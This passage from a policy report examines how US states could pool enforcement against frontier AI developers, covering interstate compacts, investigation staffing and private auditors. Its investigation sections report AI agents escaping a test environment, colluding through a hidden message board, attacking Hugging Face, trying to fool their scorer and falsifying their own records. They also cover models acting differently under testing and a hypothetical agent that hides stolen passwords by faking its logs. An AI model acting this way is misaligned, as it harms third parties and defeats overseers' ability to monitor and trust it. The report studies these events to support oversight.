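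By contrast, the *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, would put an AI policy office inside the attorney general's office. The office's purposes would include identifying regulatory barriers to AI and recommending how to remove them. A state that passed the act might hire someone with useful technical knowledge, but that person's main job would be to reduce regulation.

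### Federal equivalents and "reverse federalism"

Each of the three laws lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of some state duties. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, the state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal standard. Doing so counts as compliance with the state duty, but a developer that then breaks the federal standard violates state law.

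In California and New York this option covers only incident reports, but in Illinois it also covers the safety framework and the independent audit, which could complicate a pooled case. If a developer chose a federal standard for its framework in Illinois, Illinois would have to prove a breach of that standard, while California and New York would still have to prove that the developer broke its own published framework. The agencies could also disagree about whether a federal rule is strict enough. They should assess each new federal standard together, and a shared technical office could compare it with the state requirements for all three.

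MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed the laws' common framework as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". The phrase seems to mean that states pass matching laws first, companies follow them everywhere, and Congress may later adopt the result. OpenAI also wants Congress to act, and in June 2026 it published a proposal for a federal framework (Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

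Gellman (2025), in *Is There Any Way Forward for Privacy Legislation in the United States?*, makes a similar argument about privacy law. He thinks state laws could become alike enough to form the basis of a federal law that both businesses and consumers would accept, though he is not optimistic that this will happen.

The plan appeals to developers because they would need only one compliance programme. They also have reason to endorse a standard they can already meet, before states try anything stricter. OpenAI's later request that California strengthen SB 53 is evidence against that motive, but states should still judge the common text by whether it would reveal a dangerous model rather than by how many companies support it.

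### What one set of evidence can prove

Suppose a large developer promises in its published framework to test whether each model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. In 2028 the developer releases a model without running the test and publishes a statement that it followed the framework. The same emails and test logs could prove a breach in California, New York and Illinois. If each court imposed the maximum for a first violation, the developer would pay $3 million in total. A second violation could cost $7 million, because the maximum rises to $3 million in New York and Illinois but stays at $1 million in California.

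For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, those totals are about 0.6 and 1.4 per cent of that revenue. They are still modest, but the second and third cases would cost the states little because one team would already have done the technical work.

Small differences in wording can still produce different results. A developer that reported an incident ten days after discovering it would meet California's normal 15-day deadline but might miss the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois. The 72-hour deadlines also run from when the developer had good reason to believe an incident had occurred. Investigators working for all three states would therefore need to record both when employees first suspected a problem and when they confirmed it.

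A judgment in one state may help the others. Courts often prevent a company from disputing a fact that it has already litigated and lost, even when the new opponent took no part in the earlier case. If a California court found that the developer had skipped the test, New York might not have to prove it again. But some states do not allow this, and judges may refuse it to a plaintiff who could easily have joined the first case. If California lost, New York could still bring its own case, because it was not a party to the first one.

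States without a frontier law can use the same evidence under their consumer protection statutes if the false statement was likely to mislead customers. Many of those statutes direct courts to follow federal decisions on unfair and deceptive practices, so the state laws already match to some extent. It would be much harder to base such a case on a private safety commitment that no customer saw.

States can pool enforcement only if they may lawfully share evidence, and the merger act shows how a statute can allow this. Colorado's version, *Senate Bill 25-126*, leaves the attorney general free to share filings with the attorney general of another state that has passed the act or an equivalent, provided that state's confidentiality rules are at least as protective. The ULC expected this to encourage early coordination among attorneys general (Cozen O'Connor's *Washington and Colorado Enact Uniform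 Premerger Notification Laws*).

California and Illinois could each add a similar clause to their frontier laws, which do not clearly let them send developers' reports to other states. The clause should cover the administering agencies as well as the attorneys general. It should also let a recipient show the reports to technologists it has formally appointed, because few of the states' own staff could interpret them. Uniform acts usually include another useful provision, which directs judges to consider the need for consistency with other states when they interpret the text.

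### From a drafted compact to a working commission

No state legislature appears to have considered an interstate compact for overseeing AI developers, and there seems to be no published draft of one. Some commentators call for a "compact" on AI but mean a division of responsibilities between the federal government and the states. Anyone designing an interstate compact on AI therefore has to reason from compacts on other subjects.

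Officials and specialists usually draft a compact with help from an organisation such as the Council of State Governments, then invite comments and revise it. Each legislature must pass substantially the same text, because a state that changes an important term has not accepted the others' offer. When enough states have enacted it, the compact takes effect and each member appoints a commissioner. The commission then elects officers, writes bylaws and rules, hires staff and sets up its systems.

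| Compact | Final text | Enough states enacted it | First routine work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance product approval | 2003 | 2006 | 2007 |
| Medical licensing | September 2014 | May 2015 | April 2017 |
| Psychology practice across state lines | February 2015 | April 2019 | July 2020 |

The medical and psychology compacts each needed seven states to start. The medical compact reached that number in eight months, while the psychology compact took more than four years. The medical commission still needed almost two more years to issue its first licence.

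States can form a compact faster when they fear losing power to Congress. Officials drafted the Multistate Tax Compact in 1966, while Congress was considering limits on how states taxed out-of-state companies, and seven states had enacted it by August 1967. Current federal pressure on state AI laws might have the same effect, but it might also divide the states by party more than the tax dispute did.

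Legislative calendars add to the delay. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota normally hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. If drafters finished an AI compact in the autumn of 2027, those four states would normally not consider it until 2029.

### When Congress must consent

The Constitution forbids states from entering into "any Agreement or Compact" with one another without the consent of Congress. The Supreme Court has never given this clause its literal meaning, which would cover almost any deal between states. In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), a boundary dispute, the Court explained that the clause is aimed at combinations that increase the states' political power and may interfere with federal supremacy.

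The Court applied this test to a joint agency in *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978). Companies facing the Commission's audits argued that the tax compact was void because Congress had never approved it. The Court disagreed by seven votes to two. It reasoned that the compact let members do only what they could have done alone, and that they had given up no sovereign power, since each could reject the Commission's rules and leave at any time.

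An AI commission designed that way would probably not need consent. It would examine developers for its member states, using powers the states already had, and leave penalties to them. A commission that could license models or forbid their release nationwide would be much more open to legal challenge. Opponents would also argue that frontier AI affects national security, where federal supremacy matters more than it does in corporate tax. That objection has some merit, and no court has ruled on it.

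Members could ask for consent anyway. When Congress approves a compact on a subject it could regulate itself, the compact becomes federal law and overrides conflicting state law. But Congress can attach conditions or never vote, and if the request failed, opponents could argue that the compact had needed consent all along. Going without consent can also leave a compact's legality in doubt for years. The Court did not settle the companies' challenge to the tax compact until more than a decade after that compact took effect.

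### Limits on delegating power and binding members

A compact that satisfies the federal Constitution may still conflict with a member state's constitution. Colorado belongs to the insurance product compact, whose commission sets standards for life insurance policies. One standard let insurers refuse to pay if the insured person died by suicide within two years of taking out the policy, but a Colorado statute allowed this only for the first year. In *Amica Life v. Wertz* (2020), the insured had died by suicide in the second year. Colorado's Supreme Court held that the legislature could not give an interstate agency the power to adopt rules that effectively override state statutes. The court noted that Congress had not approved the compact.

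That decision applies only in Colorado, and courts elsewhere might disagree. But Colorado would probably join an AI compact. To be safe, the commission should investigate, report and recommend standards, while each member state decides whether to enact them.

*Gillette v. Franchise Tax Board* (2015) concerned whether a state could depart from a compact's terms while remaining a member. The Multistate Tax Compact let companies divide their profits among states by giving equal weight to their sales, property and payroll. California joined in 1974 but later required most companies to count sales twice. For a company with 10 per cent of its sales, 4 per cent of its property and 4 per cent of its payroll in California, the change raised the share of profit taxable there from 6 to 7 per cent. Gillette and other companies claimed refunds, arguing that the compact bound California.

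California's Supreme Court rejected the claim. It found that the compact lacked the usual signs of a binding agreement, such as obligations among members and a joint agency with real regulatory power. California was therefore free to change the formula by an ordinary statute. Minnesota's and Oregon's highest courts later ruled against companies making similar claims.

The freedom and weak central authority that helped the tax compact avoid needing Congress's consent in *U.S. Steel* also left its members free to ignore part of it in *Gillette*. An AI compact that reliably bound its members would be more likely to need consent. A looser compact, designed to avoid that need, is probably good enough for an examination body. Its members mainly need to keep paying, protect each other's evidence and finish the examinations they start, and their other rules can differ.

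### Clauses for an AI compact

The terms below are suggestions for a small commission that examines developers and cannot punish them.

| Clause | Suggested term |
|---|---|
| Entry threshold | Takes effect when seven states have enacted it, at least two of which have a frontier AI law |
| Examination power | Three members can start an examination; courts in every member state can enforce the commission's demands |
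| Confidentiality | Commission files are exempt from every member's public-records law, with a narrow right to share them for enforcement |
| Funding | Dues based partly on population, plus developer fees where members' laws allow; no member owes more than its legislature has appropriated |
| Voting | One vote per state; two-thirds for the budget and rules; no veto for a developer's home state |
| Withdrawal | One year's notice, with a continuing duty to protect evidence and pay for work already begun |

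The insurance compact had a more flexible threshold for starting work. Its commission could begin full operations once 26 states had joined, or once the members accounted for more than 40 per cent of insurance premiums, so a few large states could have started it without waiting for dozens of small ones. An AI compact has even less need for many members, because there are so few companies to examine. But it needs some members with frontier laws, or the commission would have no safety frameworks or incident reports to check.

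One state's civil investigative demand may be hard to enforce against a company based in another state. The examination clause would help members with this in a way that a coalition cannot. An optional article of the Multistate Tax Compact lets the Commission ask the courts of any state that has adopted the article to enforce its demands for records. With a similar clause, an AI commission could go to a California court on behalf of Tennessee if California had joined. The clause would be much less useful if California, home to much of the industry, stayed out.

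Examination power should include the right to test a model as well as to read about it, because the three frontier laws do not expressly give the administering agencies the right to test. A legislature that agreed to this would create a new power under its own law, so the compact would no longer rest only on powers its members already had. Each member should still be able to create the same power for itself, which would preserve the argument from *U.S. Steel* that the commission does nothing its members could not do alone.

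A compact can also protect evidence better than a coalition's confidentiality agreement, because each legislature that enacts it exempts the files from its own public-records law. Drafters should limit the exemption to developers' confidential documents and hazardous test results, because a blanket exemption would also hide the commission's mistakes. They should also require the commission to publish its spending and a summary of each examination.

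Dues alone would probably not be enough to fund an AI commission. The ULC asks its members for about $3.6 million a year in total, with individual dues ranging from $23,275 to $207,035. If every state paid the commission on the same scale, dues would cover about 45 per cent of the $8 million sample budget for a shared technical office. Seven states would raise far less, so the commission would need developer fees from its first year or a much smaller team.

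The compact should state explicitly how a member state can withdraw. In 2023 the Supreme Court allowed New Jersey to leave a 1953 compact with New York over New York's objection, because the compact did not address withdrawal and called for open-ended cooperation. Requiring a year's notice would give the commission time to adjust its budget while still allowing a state to leave if it lost confidence in the commission.

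The compact should not set technical thresholds. The computing threshold in the frontier laws may soon be a poor guide to which models are dangerous. If the compact fixed the same threshold, changing it would normally require every member's legislature to pass an identical amendment. The compact could instead cover any developer that a member's own law regulates, so that the commission's work would change with those laws.

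### Whether permanence is worth the wait

If drafters finished an AI compact in December 2027 and it moved at the medical compact's pace, the commission would begin routine work in July 2030. At the psychology compact's pace, it would start in May 2033. Developers will have replaced their models many times by then, and Congress may have displaced some of the state laws the commission was meant to help enforce.

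A compact is harder to abandon than a coalition or a shared office. A new attorney general can leave a coalition, and a shared office that runs on annual contracts can lose its funding in a single budget. Leaving a compact normally requires the legislature to repeal a statute. The Multistate Tax Commission has operated since 1967 despite a challenge that went to the Supreme Court and California's repeal of the compact in 2012. An engineer deciding whether to leave a well-paid job would have reason to prefer an employer with that kind of record.

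But a compact's permanence is a disadvantage if the design is wrong, and nobody has yet run even a temporary shared office for examining AI. States would do better to copy the existing laws, add a common clause on sharing evidence, and set up the office by memorandum and contract. After two or three years of examinations, they would know how often a developer's home state or a public-records law had blocked their work. If either had done so repeatedly, they could propose a compact limited to enforcing demands across state lines and protecting shared files. This compact would need no new agency, and legislators could see from the blocked cases which problems it was meant to fix.

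## Investigating an advanced AI system step by step

How much of an AI investigation a coalition of states can carry out depends on how deeply it needs to examine the developer's systems. Lawyers can often show from emails and test records that a company broke a promise. To learn why a model escaped its controls, or whether the company has fixed the problem, investigators may need access to the model itself and help from people who have studied similar ones. That costs far more, so a coalition should decide early which of these questions it has to answer.

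### Three levels of inquiry

The simplest inquiry compares a developer's statements with its documents. Investigators can also test the product that customers use, or examine the developer's unreleased models, internal logs and safeguards. The costs and times below are planning assumptions, except the $400,000 figure, which comes from METR's work on the Hugging Face break-in.

| | Comparing statements with documents | Testing the released product | Examining internal systems |
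|---|---|---|---|
| Typical question | Did the developer run the tests it promised? | Does the product do what the developer tells customers? | What can the unreleased model do, and do its safeguards work? |
| Evidence | Safety framework, test results, emails, sworn testimony | Recorded prompts, replies and actions, repeated many times | The model, its activity logs and written reasoning, monitoring alerts |
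| Access | Public sources, then a civil investigative demand | Ordinary customer accounts | The developer's agreement, or an order that clearly covers running the model |
| Skills | Lawyers and investigators, with a technologist to spot gaps | A technologist who can design a test and analyse the results | Experienced model evaluators and security engineers |
| Computing cost | Under $20,000 | $400 to $50,000 | $400,000 or more |
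| Time | Two to six months | Two to eight weeks | One to four months after access begins |

The cost of testing a product depends mainly on how long each test runs. Asking a chatbot 1,000 questions 20 times each, at 2,000 tokens a time, uses 40 million tokens and would cost $400 at an assumed price of $10 per million. An agent that carries out a long series of steps might use five million tokens on one task, so running 100 such tasks ten times each would cost $50,000 at the same price.

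A state can start comparing statements before it has any confidential documents. When Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, its Attorney General claimed personal knowledge only of the company's public statements. The office made its other allegations "upon information and belief", meaning it believed them but had no first-hand knowledge of them. A state can sue on that basis, but it needs more evidence to win.

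Public documents can also be unclear about what the developer promised. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and the company denied it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). They disagreed partly about whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for any model with strong hacking skills, or only for one that could also work alone for long periods. Investigators would have to settle that question before deciding whether OpenAI had done what it promised.

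A state can test products to check claims about what customers receive, but it cannot test unreleased models this way, including the main model in the Hugging Face break-in. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on OpenAI's public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. A state could check this only by examining OpenAI's internal systems.

Deeper access also allows firmer conclusions. METR (2026) says such access let it put an upper limit on risk in one assessment without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

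### What technologists do during a case

Four former federal technology officials wrote *Working with Technologists* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), a guide to this work for state enforcers. It explains when to bring in a technical expert and what to ask for. The accompanying template from Georgetown Law lists tasks for every stage of a case.

Before an investigation opens, a technologist can read the company's public documentation and judge whether a reported practice is technically plausible. For example, if a news story claims that a model copied itself to another company's servers, the technologist can tell the lawyers whether that could have happened and what traces it would have left.

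The technologist then helps draft the civil investigative demand, because vague wording lets a company withhold what matters. A company could answer a request for "all safety information" with a stack of blog posts. It would be better to request the date, settings and full results of every hacking test on each model that employees have used since a given date, along with the name of the person who approved the model's use. If the company objects that picking out part of a dataset is too much work, the technologist can suggest that it hand over the whole dataset.

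Once the documents arrive, the technologist looks for gaps and contradictions in them, tests products, and helps lawyers question engineers under oath. If the case goes to court, the technologist can also explain the other side's expert reports and find weaknesses in them for cross-examination.

During settlement talks, the technologist turns vague aims such as "improve transparency" into commitments that somebody can check. For example, an AI developer might commit to having a person review every serious alert within 24 hours, and to keeping records that let an outsider calculate how often it met that deadline.

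Nguyen and colleagues want technologists in regular case meetings from the beginning, because technologists who learn the legal theory late cannot help much. They suggest that offices without technologists borrow staff from the state's digital service team, contact academics, or ask U.S. Digital Response, a non-profit that helps governments with technical projects. These people could greatly improve a demand for documents, but few of them will have tested a frontier model.

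### A worked investigation by ten states

Suppose that in March 2028 a developer reports a critical safety incident to California, New York and Illinois. An unreleased model, working as a coding agent inside the company, falsified its own activity log to hide that it had copied passwords for a restricted system. Seven states without frontier AI laws join the three in a coalition, and New York leads. The states want to know whether the developer followed its published safety framework, in which it promised to:

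- test every model for hacking ability before employees used it;
- have a person review each serious monitoring alert within 24 hours;
- keep agents isolated from the company's main systems.

The table gives the work in staff-weeks. Every figure is an assumption, and "state technologists" means people like those whom attorneys general employ now.

| Step | State lawyers and investigators | State technologists | Outside evaluators | Who can do it |
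|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence; agree on roles and confidentiality | 5 | 1 | 0 | State staff |
| Turn the framework into a list of checkable promises | 2 | 2 | 0 | State staff |
| Draft and negotiate demands | 7 | 3 | 1 | State staff, with brief advice |
| Compare documents with the promises | 20 | 10 | 2 | State staff, with brief advice |
| Question employees under oath | 9 | 3 | 1 | State staff, with brief advice |
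| Test the released product | 2 | 6 | 2 | State staff, with brief advice |
| Analyse the incident logs | 1 | 5 | 16 | Outside evaluators |
| Test the unreleased model and its safeguards | 1 | 3 | 24 | Outside evaluators |
| Hear the developer's response and write up findings | 6 | 4 | 4 | Both |
| Design and negotiate remedies | 7 | 3 | 4 | Both |
| **Total** | **60** | **40** | **54** | |

The states need only dates to check whether the developer kept its promise to test the model before employees used it. If employees began using the model on 3 February and the developer ran its hacking test on 10 February, the developer broke the promise. An investigator could prove this by comparing the test report with the access records.

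To check the promise about alerts, a technologist could compare the log of alerts with the log of reviews and find, say, that staff reviewed 340 of 400 serious alerts on time. But this model falsified its activity log, so the monitoring system may have failed to raise some alerts. Evaluators would have to use other records, such as network traffic, to reconstruct what the model did and work out which alerts were missing.

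Isolation is the hardest of the three promises to check. Evaluators would need the model, a copy of the company's environment, and someone who knows how to safely run the model there and test whether it can reach the main systems. The developer might also argue that it never promised perfect isolation. Experts can tell a court what precautions were normal at the time, but the court will decide what the promise meant.

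State staff would do 65 per cent of the work (100 of 154 staff-weeks). The evaluators would spend 40 of their 54 staff-weeks on the incident logs and the unreleased model. If the documents already proved a breach, the states could skip both steps and finish in 104 staff-weeks. But they would then have to negotiate a remedy without knowing how the model got round its controls, and would struggle to tell whether the developer's repair worked.

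Coordination would add about 43 staff-weeks, at one person-month for each of the ten members, bringing the total to 197. If California, New York and Illinois each did the whole job alone, they would need a combined 462 staff-weeks.

If five of the ten states had a technologist to lend, each would lend theirs for eight weeks. If the shared technical office described earlier did the evaluators' work as well, it would need 94 staff-weeks, or nearly 22 person-months. The office's sample plan reserved 17 person-months a year for emergencies, so one incident of this size would use up the reserve and take time from other work. Hiring the evaluators instead, at an assumed $10,000 a week, would cost $540,000.

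No one on a team of four lawyers and investigators, five technologists and four evaluators would have more than 15 weeks of work. But the evaluators cannot start until the developer gives them access, and employees' testimony may lead to new requests for documents. Planning for six months would be reasonable if the developer cooperated. If it fought the demands in court, the investigation could easily take more than a year.

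### What METR established about the Hugging Face break-in

This plan can be checked against a real incident. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Eight days later OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt was on contract from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

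OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the targets were impossible to break into in the intended way, and many agents assigned to them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a shared place to leave messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scoring worked so they could fool it.

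Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work because they mistakenly thought the scorer would read them. OpenAI was not checking the records in that way. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, all small experiments that were easy to spot.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and written reasoning, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI also gave them free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model to analyse the material, and they estimated that they used about $400,000 worth.

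They needed that help because many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to several million tokens. If the average was three million, or a little over two million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 100 working years to read them all.

The investigators could not run the unreleased model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The agreement also ruled out several subjects, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had penetrated its systems, whether its planned repairs were adequate, and how training had produced the behaviour. METR therefore explained in considerable detail what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had taken proper care.

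### What California alleges

On the question of care, California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models could behave deceptively and destructively, removed safeguards from them, and tested them in an environment with known weaknesses. It claims that the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies while telling the public that it tested its models under strict control.

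The state sued on 16 November 2026 under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that the public shares. It did not need SB 53, whose reporting rules had not covered the break-in. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, but it had disclosed only 27 of these incidents to the public. If a court accepts those figures, they would be powerful evidence of deception that a lawyer can understand without technical help.

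OpenAI denies that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said California was singling out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

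The state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also asks for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, and METR's investigators used about that much worth of computing. The court could instead count every misleading statement, or every customer who saw one, which would make the total much larger.

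### Whether state staff could have reached the same findings

State staff could have made some of METR's findings with the same access, but not all of them.

| Finding | Could pooled state staff have made it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI approved new tests two days after opening a security investigation | Yes, from documents and testimony |
| About 1,200 agents shared messages, and about 700 joined the attack | Probably, if a technologist had the full data and AI tools |
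| Agents falsified some of their records | Perhaps the obvious cases; experts would have to rule out subtler ones |
| Most agents joined to learn how the scoring worked | Not reliably without experienced evaluators |

The timing of the new tests may be the most useful finding for a lawyer. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic brought down an internal OpenAI system, and the company began a security investigation the next day. It replaced the system on 6 July and approved new tests on 7 July. The agents set up their new message board on 8 July. California could argue from this sequence that OpenAI had fair warning. OpenAI could reply that it had found and repaired a specific flaw before it restarted. State investigators could establish the dates without understanding how the agents got in.

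Counting the agents and messages took more skill. OpenAI supplied records from a store of about 20 million files and folders, roughly 1.2 million of which were pieces of messages. Sorting them was ordinary data work on a large scale, and a good technologist in an attorney general's office could have done much of it.

Explaining the agents' motives was harder. Their messages were cryptic, and the AI tools that summarised them made mistakes. One tool left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues caught these errors partly because they had studied AI agents before. A technologist who normally works on privacy cases might have accepted a plausible but incorrect summary.

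Access was the larger obstacle. California had the legal power to demand evidence, but it apparently saw far less than METR, a non-profit that had only an invitation. METR's investigators had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts within three weeks of starting. California served its subpoena on 30 September, five weeks after METR had published. According to the complaint, by mid-November OpenAI had produced only public material, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders.

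OpenAI had reason to treat METR and California differently. METR agreed to limited questions and to redactions, and it could not sue. Anything OpenAI gave California might become evidence against the company. California also sued only 47 days after serving the subpoena. A dispute over a broad demand can take months, so more material may yet emerge.

States could build on METR's existing work. Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. A civil investigative demand for the private report and the transcripts behind it would be narrow and hard to call burdensome.

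The states would still need to turn that material into evidence a court would accept. METR's investigators relied on OpenAI's word for several facts and on AI tools for much of the analysis, and a defence lawyer would attack both. *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement* (2026), a proposal published by Georgetown Law, calls for a board that could produce forensic evidence ready for trial, and a bureau to help agencies write and police orders requiring companies to redesign products. Until such bodies exist, a coalition should have its experts keep copies of their data, instructions to AI tools and checks, so that another expert can repeat the work.

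### Who decides what evaluators see

OpenAI chose which dates METR's investigators could examine. It also asked them to add one of their seven questions, which was whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That was a fair question, and the design had contributed. However, a report is likely to be easier on the company if investigators are allowed to ask why the exercise went wrong but not whether the safeguards were adequate.

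OpenAI also chose the evidence for the investigators' first two visits, about 285 transcripts that it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators complained that the set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler search for every agent that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues then checked the new set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. State staff could use the same method on any developer's records. If they traced every message in a random sample of 100 to a transcript, they could be 95 per cent confident that less than about 3 per cent of all the messages came from agents whose transcripts they did not have.

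Companies also control what evaluators publish. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues wrote that, apart from the removals noted in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its broad conclusions about risk, but a state would have little basis for checking them.

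Evaluators who work by invitation have a further reason for caution. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. A state does not need an invitation, so it could ask for things that METR could not insist on.

A coalition that appoints an evaluator should therefore set the questions and dates itself. The evaluator should choose the samples, report to the states without redactions, and record every request that the company refuses. The developer could still ask the states to keep trade secrets out of anything they publish. According to The Decoder, METR has also called for investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR could do neither in the OpenAI investigation, and the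 states should ask for both kinds of access.

### Protecting model access and trade secrets

Evaluators are attractive targets for thieves because they often have unusually free access to powerful models. Thieves got hold of some of METR's API keys, the codes that let a program use a company's model. They ran up about $600,000 of usage before anyone noticed weeks later, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. The extra traffic did not stand out because METR often runs very large tests. METR was not paying for the usage, so it received no bill, and it had no way to cap spending on each key.

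A state office would have the same weaknesses if a developer gave it free access. It should insist on a separate key for each person and test, each with a spending limit and an expiry date. Someone should compare usage with the test schedule every day. A person who stole a key to an unreleased model without safeguards could do much more harm than running up a large bill. Evaluators should use such a model only on the developer's premises or on a dedicated machine with no internet connection.

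Working on the premises also protects trade secrets, but it slows the work and makes errors harder to fix. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm which agent had given a particular order, because they added that episode to their report after leaving OpenAI. A coalition should arrange for its evaluators to return while they are writing, and to keep on site a sealed copy of their notes and extracts that both sides can consult later.

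Limits on processing speed can also slow an investigation. OpenAI first let the METR team process 40 million tokens a minute and later raised this to 400 million. At the lower rate, one pass through 3.9 billion tokens, the volume assumed above, would take over an hour and a half. At the higher rate it would take about ten minutes, which leaves time to repeat an analysis that went wrong. The states should write a minimum rate into the access agreement, since a developer could otherwise use a low rate to obstruct an investigation without refusing any request.

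### Models that change their behaviour or their records

A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. The ExploitGym agents knew they were in a test, and many chose actions based on what they believed the scorer would check. To learn how a model normally behaves, an evaluator should start with logs of real work, build tests from those tasks, and remove clues that they are tests. If the model behaves worse in the real logs than in the tests, the developer's own results may be too favourable.

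Rare misbehaviour is easy to miss even if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Suppose a model breaks its rules once in every 1,000 tasks. A trial of 100 tasks would miss this 90 per cent of the time, and the evaluator would need about 3,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A developer that runs millions of tasks a day would encounter it thousands of times, which is another reason to ask for internal logs.

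The logs may be wrong. In the Hugging Face incident, agents found a way to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. Investigators should compare an agent's transcript with records the agent could not reach, such as those kept by network equipment or by the company it contacted. Hugging Face's records, for instance, would show which files the agents requested.

Monitoring systems deserve similar suspicion. METR has testified to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Investigators' own tools can have the same problem. METR's investigators analysed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model behind about 5 per cent of the agents involved. They found that it often adopted the agents' point of view and in one case failed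 to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule this out.

A coalition could reduce this risk by repeating the most important analyses with another company's model, or with an open model run on the states' own computers. It could also have people check a random sample of the results. To show a developer's files to a rival's model, the states would first need the developer's consent or a secure system of their own.

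### Evidence that goes out of date

On 6 July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew there was an investigation, the company replaced the faulty system, which erased the messages that agents had left there. The repair was sensible, and nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to hide anything. But Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before that date, so they could say little about how the agents' cooperation had begun. A safety framework could require developers to copy the affected records before repairing a system.

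Shutting down the main model protected the public but prevented outsiders from testing it. The model's files still existed in encrypted form in late July, so a court could perhaps order OpenAI to restore them under guard.

States can require preservation without taking possession of a dangerous model. The developer would keep the files offline and give the lead state a cryptographic hash of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Months later, an evaluator could recalculate the codes to confirm that the files had not changed.

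Models also improve during an investigation. METR tracks this with a "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons on mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. On a new and harder set of tasks, the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

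At that rate, the horizon would grow about threefold during a six-month investigation and tenfold in a year. Over the four years that several earlier technology cases took, it would grow by a factor of about 10,000. That is too large to treat as a forecast, but it shows how little investigators might learn about a model's successors by testing today's model. The figures apply to tasks much like software work, so they do not measure how fast a model's ability to deceive or to help with a weapon is growing.

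Proof that a developer skipped a test in February 2028 will still be valid in 2030, because it concerns what the company did on a certain date. Proof that a model could not break out of its test environment, however, applies only to that model, with the tools and computing power it had at the time. A coalition with few experts should therefore have its own staff collect proof of broken promises first, and save the evaluators for questions about the model the developer is using now.

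## Using independent private auditors

A state that cannot hire evaluators can have developers hire private auditors, which are independent organisations that assess a developer or its systems under state rules. The developer usually pays, and the state needs only enough staff to write the rules and judge the results. California passed two laws in 2026 to recognise such auditors, and Illinois will require large developers to have a yearly audit from 2028.

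### California's two auditor laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a process for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing how to measure them. Applicants must send the agency their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must also have a procedure for suspending or removing an organisation that misrepresents its work, has a conflict of interest or lets its cybersecurity lapse.

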